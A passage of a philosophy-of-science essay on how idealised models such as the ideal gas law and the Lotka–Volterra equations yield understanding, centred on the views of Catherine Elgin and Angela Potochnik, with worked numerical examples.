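# Understanding through idealised models: the accounts of Elgin and Potochnik

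## What understanding and idealisation mean

In the philosophy of science, an idealisation is an assumption that scientists make without regard for whether it is true, often knowing that it is false. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as if they took up no room and exerted no force on one another. Biologists explain how natural selection spreads a trait by treating the population as infinitely large. No gas or population is like that, yet these explanations are among the best in physics and biology, and people who learn them seem to gain some understanding of gases and evolution.

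The puzzle is how false assumptions can contribute to understanding. Knowledge requires truth, so nobody can know that gas molecules are points, because they are not. If understanding also requires truth, the false assumptions cannot be part of what a physicist understands about a gas, and their role in the explanation has to be accounted for in some other way. If understanding can include falsehoods, it must still be distinguished from a satisfying mistake. The philosophers Catherine Elgin, of Harvard University, and Angela Potochnik, of the University of Cincinnati, hold that understanding can include falsehoods, and that idealisations often help because they are false. Their opponents hold that only the truths in an idealised explanation make up the understanding, even if the falsehoods were useful in reaching it.

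In *An Anatomy of Understanding*, Elgin (2023) briefly argues that understanding a subject matter cannot consist only of having true beliefs, because science gives us understanding by using models, idealisations and distortions. This conclusion needs a further premise, that what science uses to produce understanding is also part of the understanding. Her opponents reject this premise. Models can help produce understanding without being part of it, just as a ladder gets a builder onto a roof without being part of the roof.

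Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, doubts that false assumptions will drop out as science improves. Scientists do expect to replace today's models, she says, but the better models will contain distortions of their own. Potochnik adds, in *Abandoning Veritism*, that scientists go on using idealised explanations even where they already have more accurate ones. (Veritism is the view that explanation and understanding require truth.) Both sides therefore have to account for these falsehoods as a lasting part of science.

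For most of the twentieth century, philosophers treated understanding as what Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, calls a "tag-along" to explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces much of the neglect to Carl Hempel, the leading theorist of explanation after the Second World War. He took understanding to be largely a matter of feeling, which a bad explanation can produce and a good one can fail to produce. Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological side, since knowing something requires believing it, yet few conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. From the 1990s Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig brought understanding back into epistemology, the theory of knowledge. In the 2000s Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, which removed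 much of Hempel's reason for distrust. Four books on understanding followed in 2017. Elgin's *True Enough* and Potochnik's *Idealization and the Aims of Science* give falsehood a positive role in understanding. De Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* ties understanding to theories that scientists find intelligible. Kareem Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* keeps it much closer to knowledge.

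### Understanding-why, objectual understanding and knowledge

People use the word "understand" for several states, and an argument about one may not carry over to the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sorts them by grammar. Someone who understands *that* a meeting starts at two has propositional understanding, which is often little more than knowing the fact. Someone who understands *why* a house burnt down has understanding-why, or explanatory understanding. Someone who understands thermodynamics or the American presidency has objectual understanding, which is understanding of a whole subject whose parts depend on one another.

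A person can know an isolated fact with little effort, such as learning that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing what rain is or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more work and involves seeing how things connect. Even knowing a cause may not be enough. Bradford Skow, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, describes someone who knows that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it went into acid, but not how acid turns the paper red. Skow denies that this person understands why it changed colour. Stephen Grimm objects that a standard this high would rule out most everyday understanding, since people take themselves to understand why their eyes water over a chopped onion without knowing any of the chemistry. They disagree about how much grasping understanding requires, that is, how firm a hold on an explanation a person needs to reason with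 it and use it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding a subject is just a great deal of understanding-why. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, proposes a way to reduce objectual understanding to the explanatory kind. Christoph Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, argues that neither reduces to the other and that neither is a form of knowledge. This matters for the debate over idealisation because the parties tend to start from different places. Elgin's short argument is about whole subject matters, while Khalifa's book is mostly about explanations of particular facts. A false assumption might be tolerable somewhere in a person's picture of thermodynamics but not as the stated reason why a particular flask burst.

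Philosophers call a state factive if a person can be in it only when its content is true, the standard example being knowledge. Most writers take understanding-why to be factive as well, but they have two different requirements in mind. Alison Hills says that nobody can understand why something is so if it is not so. Duncan Pritchard's example concerns the explanation instead. A man who thinks an arsonist burnt down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burnt down, although it did. Idealised explanations easily meet Hills's requirement, since the pressure of the heated gas really did rise. They have trouble with Pritchard's requirement that the explanation be true, but their error differs from the man's. He is wrong about the cause, whereas the physicist correctly identifies heating as the cause but gives a false account of what the gas is made of. Pritchard's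 example shows that some errors destroy understanding-why, but leaves open whether this kind does.

Objectual understanding allows more flexibility about how much must be true. If understanding a subject required every belief about it to be true, a single minor error would disqualify an expert, which hardly anyone accepts. If it required no truth at all, a coherent delusion would count, and two people who contradicted each other on every point could understand the subject equally well. Most philosophers want something in between, but they disagree about whether the false beliefs may be central. Elgin thinks they may. One of her examples, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is a child who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, so the child is wrong on the main point. But she has some understanding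 of evolution, and a far better one than a classmate who thinks humans did not evolve.

Pritchard has a reply that applies to idealisations in particular. A competent physicist who uses the ideal gas law does not believe that gases consist of points. She accepts the assumption for the sake of the calculation, knowing it is false, and would understand gases less well if she took it for fact. She may therefore have no false beliefs about gases. Elgin grants this. The concession makes Elgin's position less surprising, but it leaves open whether understanding consists only of what people believe or also of what they accept and reason with.

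### Idealisations and the representations they support

Philosophers often use "idealisation" both for a false assumption and for the model that contains it, but Potochnik distinguishes the two. The assumption that a gas consists of non-interacting point particles is an idealisation. The ideal gas law, which the assumption makes possible, is an idealised representation. Potochnik writes that an idealised representation should be approximately true, but an idealisation need not be. Nearly everyone agrees that idealised representations help people understand the world. Potochnik argues that the false assumptions themselves contribute directly to that understanding, which others deny.

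Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, uses "abstraction" for descriptions that omit detail but remain literally true, and "idealisation" for descriptions that treat things as having features they lack. Every description omits something, so abstraction is unavoidable, but a scientist could in principle do without idealisation. The simplest models of natural selection involve both. They abstract by describing a population only by how common each variant of a single gene is, and they idealise by treating the population as infinite and free of mutation.

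The distinction between omitting a factor and imagining it absent is harder to maintain in equations. A biologist writing in prose can simply not mention chance fluctuations, but leaving them out of an equation for how gene frequencies change amounts to setting them to zero. Godfrey-Smith points out that a modeller who claims only to have omitted friction has usually imagined that there is none.

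Approximation is different again. Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, works through the case of a body of unit mass falling through thin air. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k a small friction coefficient, the speed v changes at the rate dv/dt = g − kv, and a body that starts from rest has at time t the speed

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

Early in the fall the first term, v = gt, is very nearly right. As an inexact description of the body falling in air, it is an approximation. It also gives the exact speed of a second body, one falling in a vacuum, and a physicist who introduces that body has an idealisation in Norton's sense. Norton uses the word for the imagined system, while Potochnik uses it for the assumption that there is no air. An approximation cannot always be turned into an idealised system. A colony of bacteria grows roughly exponentially,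 and the fit improves as the colony gets larger, because treating whole bacteria as a continuous quantity introduces less error. But a colony of infinitely many bacteria does not grow exponentially or in any other way, since the growth law reduces to "infinity equals infinity".

Elgin thinks that calling idealised models "approximately true" doesn't resolve the puzzle, because the phrase covers too many different things. A model might be slightly off in every case, or close in nearly all cases and badly off in a few. Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it passes from one material into another, holds only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction, and most materials are not like that. Economic models of rational buyers describe no actual buyer well, but they can still describe a market if the buyers' quirks cancel out. Anyone who defends a model as a good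 approximation has to say which kind of inaccuracy it has and why that kind is harmless for the question at hand. This demand is fair, but it also applies to Potochnik, who requires idealised representations to be approximately true.

### Carbon dioxide in two containers

The ideal gas law is the stock example in this literature, and putting numbers into it shows what the idealisations cost. The law is

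PV = nRT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the absolute temperature and R a constant, about 0.0831 when pressure is in bar and volume in litres. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals proposed a more accurate equation. In the form that LibreTexts' *van der Waal's Constants for Real Gases* gives, it is

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a corrects for the attraction between molecules and b for their size. Solving for the pressure shows how each of them works:

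P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

Molecules take up room, so they have less space to move in than the container's full volume, which raises the pressure. They also attract one another, so they strike the walls less hard, which lowers it. The attraction term depends on the square of the density, so it grows quickly as the gas is squeezed. Setting a and b to zero turns the equation back into PV = nRT, and those zeros are the idealisations. The ideal gas law has no symbol for attraction or molecular size, but it still treats both as zero, whereas a prose description could omit them without implying that they are zero.

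For carbon dioxide, Purdue University's *Deviations from the Ideal Gas Law* lists an a that converts to 3.64 L² bar/mol² and a b of 0.0427 L/mol. One mole, about 44 grams, at 300 kelvin (27 °C) then has these pressures:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Ideal value too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

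In the large container, the two corrections together come to about 0.004 bar, which is too small to matter for most purposes. In the small one, molecular size adds about 4.7 bar to the pressure and attraction reduces it by about 14.6 bar. The assumptions are equally false of carbon dioxide in both containers, since the molecules are the same, but they cause a serious error only in the small one.

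Both columns are calculations, not measurements. The van der Waals equation is also an idealised representation, and its constants vary slightly from table to table. The LibreTexts values, for example, give 39.9 bar in the small container. The equation is more accurate than PV = nRT but less general. As Purdue University notes, PV = nRT is the same for every gas, while a and b have to be looked up for each one, and the a for carbon dioxide is about a hundred times the a for helium. Physicists can get still more accuracy from the virial equation, which lets them add as many correction terms as they choose to calculate.

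Some philosophical texts, including Elgin's, call PV = nRT "Boyle's" law or model. Boyle's own law covers only the case of fixed temperature, where pressure times volume stays constant. Elgin's 2022 article also misprints the van der Waals equation as k = n²a/V², which is only the attraction term set equal to an unexplained k. Her argument does not depend on the error, but the printed formula cannot be used to calculate pressure.

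The size of the error also depends on the question. Suppose someone heats the half-litre container from 300 to 330 kelvin. The pressure rises by 5.0 bar according to the ideal gas law and by about 5.5 bar according to the van der Waals equation. The ideal gas law is off by ten bar on the pressure but only half a bar on the rise. It therefore gives a good explanation of why the pressure went up when the container got hot, even for a gas this dense. It can't explain why the pressure is nearer 40 bar than 50, because most of the explanation is the attraction between molecules, which the law sets to zero.

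## Understanding as a state of mind and as an achievement

Potochnik calls understanding both a cognitive state and an epistemic achievement. The state is a person's grasp of an explanation. The achievement also depends on how the world is, because an explanation can seem clear to someone and still be wrong.

Pritchard's man, who blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring caused, has the state of mind without the achievement. Suppose he has thought it through and can tell his neighbours how the flames spread from the porch and what would have happened if he had locked the gate. He reasons as people do when they understand a fire, but his explanation is wrong because there was no arsonist. Practising it until it was fluent would bring him no closer to understanding why his house burnt down.

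A person can know why something happens without understanding why. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes a man who knows only that greenhouse gases cause most global warming. He has heard this many times from serious news outlets, and it is true, so Páez accepts that he knows why the earth is warming. But the man has no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883, so Páez concludes that he does not understand why. To answer such questions, he would need to know something about how the atmosphere works in general. Páez therefore follows Grimm in treating understanding-why as objectual understanding on a small scale, which reverses Khalifa's proposal to build objectual understanding out of understanding-why.

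### What grasping requires

Most philosophers say that the man who has only heard about greenhouse gases has an explanation but does not grasp it. "Grasp" is a metaphor, though, and they disagree about what it stands for. One way to compare their analyses is to apply them to a student who has memorised PV = nRT and knows what each letter means, but has never used the formula. Her teacher asks her why the pressure rises inside a sealed steel can left next to a heater.

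Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), analyses grasping as a kind of control over an explanation, which consists of a set of abilities. If heating is the reason why the pressure in the can rose, then someone who understands this can, in the right circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of the rise;
2. explain the rise in her own words;
3. conclude that the pressure rose, given the information that somebody heated the can;
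4. draw similar conclusions about similar cases, such as a car tyre that warms up on a long drive;
5. give heating as the reason, given the information that the pressure rose;
6. give the right reason in similar cases, such as a tyre that is harder at the end of the drive than at the start.

The student may be able to follow her teacher's explanation, but she can't yet do much else on the list. If she learns to put numbers into the formula, she can predict that heating the can from 300 to 330 kelvin will raise the pressure by a tenth, and she can make the same kind of prediction for the tyre. She still can't explain the rise, because the formula would also hold if someone had pumped in more gas or crushed the can. Nor does the formula show that the heat raised the pressure rather than the reverse, since an equation can be read in either direction. By Hills's standard, she can predict the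 pressure but doesn't yet understand why it rose.

The requirement that people be able to explain things in their own words may be too strict. Páez takes up an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton that people can learn causes from images and physical models without being able to state what they have learnt. Someone who turns the handle of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards against the stars, yet be unable to say why. Khalifa has replied that we can still treat explanation as the ideal in such cases, and judge the orrery by how nearly it gives a person what a good explanation would. That seems right about the orrery, but it doesn't help Hills much. If a person who cannot put the explanation into words still has some understanding, the abilities on her list are better treated as signs of understanding than as a set of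 requirements a person must meet in full.

De Regt starts from theories, and says that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. His standard example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a great many molecules in motion. Heating the can makes the molecules move faster, so they strike the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Someone who can reason like this knows roughly what to expect before calculating anything. She can also see why PV = nRT becomes unreliable when the gas is dense, because molecules that are close together pull on one another. The student with only the formula could see that P must rise if T does and nothing else changes, but not why. She also could not tell from the formula that it gives a pressure ten bar too high for the half-litre of carbon dioxide.

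Intelligibility in this sense depends on the scientists as well as on the theory. Christiaan Huygens and other contemporaries of Newton could make no sense of a force that acted across empty space, while later physicists were comfortable reasoning with one. De Regt accepts that what scientists can work with depends on their skills and training, so a theory with useful pictures may suit one group while another prefers abstract mathematics. But intelligibility can't be enough for understanding, since scientists might find a bad theory easy to reason with. De Regt therefore also requires the explanation built on the theory to fit the observations and be consistent with itself.

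Khalifa doubts that philosophers need a special notion of grasping. His thesis, which Páez quotes, is that the theory of how people know scientific explanations already covers everything of philosophical interest in scientific understanding. On this view, the man who has heard about greenhouse gases knows one explanatory fact and needs to know more, such as how the gases trap heat and how long they stay in the air, but he isn't missing a special mental act. He also needs to know these facts as scientists do. Khalifa says that scientists consider the plausible explanations of a phenomenon, compare them by scientific methods, and believe whichever one the comparison supports.

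The student has done none of this. To do it for the can, she would have to think of other ways the pressure might have risen. Gas could have leaked in from outside, which she could check by weighing the can. Something inside could have reacted and given off more gas, in which case the pressure would stay high after the can had cooled. If she ruled these out and concluded that the heater was responsible, she would know why the pressure rose, and by then she would probably have most of the abilities on Hills's list. Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities, but he thinks they come with knowing explanations properly and do not need a separate theory.

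The accounts of Hills and Khalifa usually agree about people who have worked out an explanation for themselves, but differ about people who have accepted one on someone's word. Hills says that the man in Páez's example does not understand why the earth is warming if he can't do anything with what he has heard. Khalifa allows a minimal kind of understanding to anyone who believes a roughly correct explanation, so the man has a little understanding and a climate scientist has a great deal. Khalifa's verdict has some plausibility, because the man is better placed than someone who thinks the sun is getting hotter. But it makes the lowest grade of understanding very easy to reach. The student could reach it by memorising the sentence "the pressure rose because the heater warmed the gas", if she believed it.

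### The feeling of understanding

None of these analyses mentions a feeling, though people often have one when an explanation becomes clear to them, the "aha" that Hempel distrusted. J. D. Trout renewed the warning in 2002, using evidence from psychology. People who learn how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it (hindsight bias), and people are generally more confident in their judgements than their accuracy justifies. Trout argued that both tendencies can produce a sense of understanding when the explanation is poor. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe presumably found their explanations as satisfying as modern astronomers find theirs. Trout concluded that philosophers should judge an explanation by whether it describes the causes accurately and ignore how it feels.

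Grimm replied in 2009 that the feeling is more reliable than this suggests, as long as the person's other beliefs are mostly true. An explanation feels right when it fits what someone already believes about the world, and one that fits mostly true beliefs is more likely to be true than one that doesn't. On this view, the early astronomers' sense of fit was sound, but they were judging fit against false background beliefs. The reply is plausible for a mechanic listening to an engine, whose background beliefs have been tested many times. It is less helpful in new areas of a science, where the background beliefs may themselves be in doubt and nobody can tell by feeling whether they are true.

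Psychologists have since measured something close to what Trout was worried about. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learnt to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip or a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items. They answered a question about each that required understanding its mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

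Across several versions of the experiment, participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. General overconfidence doesn't fully explain the drop, because participants overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil (2003) adds that people were very surprised by their own ignorance.

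The basic result has held up. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, extended the experiments to schoolchildren, and other researchers have found the illusion in experts. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. They tested whether having power over others makes the illusion worse, and found only a small effect.

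When people lower their ratings after writing an explanation, at least part of the drop must come from something more general than discovering particular gaps, perhaps a loss of confidence or a stricter idea of what counts as a good explanation. The usual account refers only to the gaps, as when someone trying to explain a zip notices that he doesn't know what the slider does to the teeth. But Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three preregistered studies that people who had tried to explain how a zip works also lowered their ratings of how well they understood the formation of snow. Thinking about zips can't have shown them gaps in their knowledge of snow. The size of the drop for a zip therefore doesn't measure only how badly people had misjudged their understanding of zips.

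People may overrate their understanding partly because they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio waves carry the sound. People who can operate a device may mistake that for knowing its mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI systems also encourages people to think they already know what they could look up.

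These experiments only partly support Trout. The participants rated themselves on a scale, which is not the same as having a sudden feeling of insight. They also corrected themselves once they had to produce an explanation, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. Trying to explain something appears to be a better test of whether one understands it than consulting the feeling. It still tests the state and not the achievement, since Pritchard's man would pass it easily.

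*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that the illusion affects scientific thinking too. But scientists can give incomplete explanations without being under an illusion. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, notes that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and argues that scientists who treat them as provisional can stay aware of their limits. For example, a physicist who uses PV = nRT and knows what it leaves out has an incomplete explanation but does not overestimate it.

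### Degrees of understanding

If explanations are always incomplete, understanding must come in degrees, since otherwise nobody would understand anything. A school pupil who has learnt Newton's mechanics understands something about why a dropped ball falls. In Newton's theory, the earth pulls the ball down with a force. In Einstein's general relativity there is no such force, and the ball follows the straightest path available through a spacetime curved by the earth's mass. The two theories give almost exactly the same motion for the ball. They differ slightly for Mercury, whose orbit slowly rotates. Newton's theory gives a rate of rotation that is too low by 43 arcseconds, or about a hundredth of a degree, per century.

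A physicist who knows relativity understands falling better than the pupil does. She can account for both Mercury's orbit and the ball's fall, and she can explain why the pupil's theory works so well, because Einstein's equations give nearly the same results as Newton's when gravity is weak and things move much more slowly than light. If understanding were all or nothing, we would have to say either that they understand falling equally well or that the pupil doesn't understand it at all. The second option would be hard to limit to the pupil. Páez gives the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. The theory is strictly false, but hardly anyone would say that this prevents the engineer from understanding the collapse.

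On Khalifa's account, understanding comes in degrees. One person understands why something happened better than another, other things being equal, if she grasps more of the correct explanations and how they relate to one another, or if her grasp is closer to scientific knowledge. Someone can do better by one of these standards and worse by the other. Suppose one student has memorised the van der Waals equation and another can reason well with the ideal gas law and the picture of moving molecules. The first student has the more accurate equation for the half-litre of carbon dioxide, but the second would do better at explaining why the pressure rises when the gas gets hot. It isn't obvious that either student understands gases better overall, and for many purposes it would be more informative to say what each can explain.

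An account of understanding therefore needs a condition on the mind and a condition on the world. The proposed conditions on the mind have much in common. Elgin, like Hills, thinks that grasping involves knowing how to use what one has understood, and Potochnik requires a grasp of a causal pattern that matters to the person's question. The proposed conditions on the world differ more. Hills requires the stated reason to be the real one, and Khalifa requires the explanation to be at least approximately true. In Potochnik's summary, De Regt requires only that the explanation be empirically adequate and internally consistent.

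This difference affects how we should judge the science of the past. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. They said that a candle under a glass jar went out because the air could absorb only so much phlogiston. They could give this explanation and extend it to new cases, so they had understanding as a state of mind. Páez reports that philosophers who require explanations to be true argue that we would otherwise have to accept phlogiston as a genuine explanation. De Regt and Victor Gijsbers have accepted something close to that, because they think a false theory can give real understanding if it helps scientists make successful predictions and use what they know.

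Idealisations make it harder to satisfy both conditions at once. Setting the attraction between molecules to zero makes the behaviour of a gas much easier to grasp but makes the description less true. How much inaccuracy an account of understanding can allow for the sake of an easier grasp depends on what its condition about the world requires.

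## Elgin's account: models that are true enough

Elgin holds that an explanation has to be true enough to form part of what someone understands. Roughly, its errors must not matter for the purpose it serves, but it need not be true or even approximately true. She defended this view in "True Enough" (2004), an article whose title she reused for her 2017 book. She argues against veritism, in a version she takes from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, which holds that only truths are epistemically acceptable (worth relying on when the aim is to know or understand).

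Elgin argues that any theory of what people ought to accept has to count the results of good science as acceptable, because science is one of the best examples we have of finding things out. Many of those results are inaccurate models, and she expects their replacements to be inaccurate too, so she concludes that truth cannot be the condition for acceptability.

A veritist could reply that the inaccuracies are temporary. Elgin answers with an example from the philosopher Paul Teller. The speed of sound in dry air depends on the temperature, the pressure and the mixture of gases. These vary slightly from place to place in any real room, so the air has no single speed of sound. A physicist who states one is treating the air as uniform, and better instruments would only reveal the variation in more detail. Teller's example therefore shows that exact statements about the air are idealised. But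 the veritist can still state a range, since "between 343 and 344 metres per second" may be literally true of the whole room, although a range is less convenient to calculate with.

In *Mirrors Without Warnings*, Frigg and Nguyen set out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be right: that truth is necessary for acceptability, that we have to take the claims of science literally, and that much of science is literally false yet acceptable. Elgin gives up the first claim, while Frigg and Nguyen give up the second. On their view, a model can be false when read literally but true under the right interpretation, as "love is blind" can be.

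In *Replies*, Elgin (2020) prefers to keep the word "true" for literal truth, because any two literal truths can be joined with "and" to make a third. Physicists model the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid for some purposes and as a rigid shell for others, but nobody learns anything from the statement that it is both. Elgin adds that she has not refuted veritism, only argued that its drawbacks are too great. She seems right to claim no more than that, since her argument shows that veritists need an account of models, and several have offered one.

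### Accepting a claim without believing it

Elgin agrees that scientists do not believe their idealisations. She calls their attitude "acceptance", following the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. To accept a claim is to be willing and able to use it as a basis for inference or action when one's aims are cognitive. Elgin describes acceptance as a policy, which people can adopt towards claims they know to be false.

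Tamer Nawar has suggested that a physicist could believe something true instead, such as "as an idealisation, PV = nRT". Elgin replies that this sentence can't replace the equation, because the physicist can deduce a gas's pressure from PV = nRT and the gas's amount, temperature and volume, but not from those quantities and the statement that PV = nRT is an idealisation. "PV is approximately nRT" is a better substitute, and Elgin grants that it sometimes works. Her reply is convincing about calculation, where the physicist does need the false equation as a premise. It is less clear that the physicist's understanding of the gas includes the equation itself, as well as her true beliefs about when the equation works.

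People can also put limits on what they accept. A physicist who accepts both models of the nucleus avoids committing herself to a contradiction by deciding which inferences to draw from each. Potochnik objects that a system containing both models still fails Elgin's own demand for consistency.

Some of Elgin's examples are "true enough" in the obvious sense of being close to the truth. PV = nRT is only 0.4% out for carbon dioxide in the large container. A model that treats a population as infinite is not close to the truth. As Elgin points out, a very large finite number is as far from infinity as a small one. In her replies to critics, she covers both examples by saying that felicitous falsehoods, her name for inaccurate representations that are acceptable, depart from the truth either to a negligible degree or in negligible respects. A biologist can neglect the size of a population when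 she asks how selection spreads a gene, but not when she asks whether the gene might disappear by chance.

Whether a claim is true enough therefore depends on the question. PV = nRT, for example, could explain the rise in pressure in the heated half-litre container but not the pressure it started from. Elgin allows only cognitive aims, so a falsehood is not acceptable merely because it is convenient. A company director who understates a risk to calm investors does not have a cognitive aim, so that purpose could not make the understatement acceptable in Elgin's sense.

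Elgin has described felicitous falsehoods in a weaker and a stronger way. In *True Enough*, she defines one as "an inaccurate representation whose inaccuracy does not undermine its epistemic function" (quoted in Colombo's review of the book). In her 2022 article, she goes further and says that effective models give us access to facts because of their inaccuracy. Treating gas molecules as perfect spheres easily meets the book's definition, since their real shapes hardly affect the pressure of a thin gas. It fits the later description only if physicists would miss something by including the real shapes.

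### The network and the people who maintain it

Elgin judges claims together rather than one at a time. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she says that a person who understands a topic endorses, on reflection, a connected network of commitments about it. The network must be in reflective equilibrium, grounded in fact and responsive to evidence, and the person must be able to use it in inference, argument and perhaps action. A network for gases would contain the gas laws, the picture of moving molecules, many measurements, methods for measuring pressure, and standards for how accurate a prediction should be. Some of these are true, some are felicitous falsehoods, and some, such as the methods, are neither true nor false.

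Because Elgin requires endorsement, someone can understand a theory without understanding the phenomena it explains. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, discusses a creationist called Stella who teaches the theory of evolution competently without accepting it. Elgin says that Stella understands the theory, as a literary scholar might understand *Paradise Lost*, but does not understand how life on earth became so diverse. Stella may have every ability on Hills's list and lack only the willingness to rely on the theory when she investigates living things.

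In *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*, Elgin (2005) explains reflective equilibrium with a story about a theft. Someone has taken a Latin textbook from a school locker, and three pupils may have seen it happen. One is absent-minded, one often forgets his glasses and one is a habitual liar, so nobody would rely on any of them alone. But all three describe a thief with spiked green hair, and they are not on speaking terms, so they are unlikely to have agreed on a story. The best explanation of their matching descriptions is that the thief looked like that.

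Other reports conflict with theirs. A teacher saw a young man in a green hat, and the hall monitor insists that the corridor was empty. An investigator can adjust these reports using what is known about the witnesses. The teacher is short-sighted and cannot imagine that anyone's hair would be green, so the hat may have been hair. The monitor sometimes slips away for a cigarette, and so may have missed the young man. After these adjustments the reports support one another, and together they make a better case than any does alone.

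Elgin calls the pupils' reports initially tenable commitments, meaning that they start with a little credibility but can lose it. A network of commitments is in equilibrium when its parts are reasonable in the light of one another. The equilibrium is reflective when the network is at least as reasonable as any available alternative, given the commitments people started with. Along the way, people may revise anything, including their standards of evidence, and may add claims for which they have no separate evidence. In Elgin's example, physicists had reason to accept the positron, the positively charged counterpart of the electron, because it made their theory more symmetrical, even without direct evidence of one.

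An idealisation can be justified in a similar way. Biologists know that no population is infinite, but they accept the assumption because of what they can do with it in the rest of population genetics.

Elgin leaves communities of inquirers to judge what is reasonable. Borrowing from Kant, she holds that a commitment is acceptable if the members of such a community would endorse it on reflection, acting as free and equal lawmakers for their shared inquiry. As Colombo explains, this gives scientists obligations to one another. They must not invent data, plagiarise, or try one statistical analysis after another until a result looks significant. These rules govern how scientists inquire, and following them does not guarantee that their conclusions are right.

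Colombo asks why a felicitous falsehood should not be justified by methods that tend to produce true beliefs. Elgin answers partly with a thought experiment in which a demon frustrates every method of inquiry. Even then, she says, people should prefer careful, evidence-based inquiry to jumping to conclusions. That seems right as a judgement of the inquirers, who have done nothing wrong, but they still don't understand their world. Responsible inquiry can entitle people to accept a network without giving them understanding, so Elgin also needs a connection between the network and the facts.

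### How a false model gives access to facts

For models, Elgin finds this connection in exemplification, a notion she takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In *Making Manifest*, Elgin (2011) describes it as the relation of an example to whatever it is an example of. A green sample card from a paint shop has a colour, a size, a weight and perhaps a smell, but customers use it to refer only to the colour. The card exemplifies its colour because it has the colour and refers to it. Neither a jam-jar lid of the same green nor the word "green" printed in black exemplifies the colour, since the lid does not refer to it and the word does not have it.

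A paint sample can differ to any degree from the painted wall in features it does not exemplify. Elgin uses this to explain how an idealisation can be strictly false and still give insight. Textbook diagrams of the earth's orbit, for example, usually show a long oval, although the real orbit is almost a circle. Such a diagram exemplifies being an ellipse, but not any exact shape. A student who measured it to find out how stretched the orbit is would be misreading it.

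Elgin adapts R. I. G. Hughes's scheme, which divides the use of a model into denotation, demonstration and interpretation. In denotation, the user takes the model to stand for something, as a name stands for a person. In demonstration, she reasons within the model by its own rules. In interpretation, she imputes to the thing itself the features that this reasoning has brought out. Exemplification controls which results she carries over. Elgin remarks that PV = nRT implies that the item in question is not a giraffe, but someone studying gases should not spend time on that result.

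### Predators and prey

One of Elgin's examples is the Lotka–Volterra model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the 1920s. Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had made up a larger share of the catch from the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing. Elgin describes the model in words. Its equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

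The letter x denotes the number of prey and y the number of predators, both in thousands, and t denotes time in years. The prey multiply at the rate α if there are no predators, and β measures how quickly predators catch them. The predators die off at the rate γ if there are no prey, and δ measures how much eating prey adds to the number of predators. For illustration, let α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.02.

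In the demonstration, suppose there are 40 thousand prey and 10 thousand predators. The prey are breeding exactly as fast as the predators catch them, since 1 × 40 − 0.1 × 40 × 10 = 0. The predators are increasing by 0.02 × 40 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 3 thousand a year, and the prey begin to decline as the predators increase. Once the prey fall below 25 thousand, the predators decline as well. Eventually there are few enough predators for the prey to recover, and the cycle starts again.

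We can find the average numbers without solving the equations. Dividing the first one by x gives

(1/x) dx/dt = α − βy

The left-hand side is the rate at which the logarithm of x changes. Over a complete cycle x returns to its starting value, so these changes add up to zero, and the average of α − βy must be zero. The average number of predators is therefore α/β, or 10 thousand. The same reasoning with the second equation gives an average of γ/δ, or 25 thousand, for the prey.

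Now suppose people harvest both species at a rate of 0.1 a year. The prey's growth rate α drops to 0.9 and the predators' death rate γ rises to 0.6, while β and δ stay the same.

| | Average prey (thousands) | Average predators (thousands) | Predators' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harvesting | 25 | 10 | 29% |
| Harvesting both at rate 0.1 | 30 | 9 | 23% |

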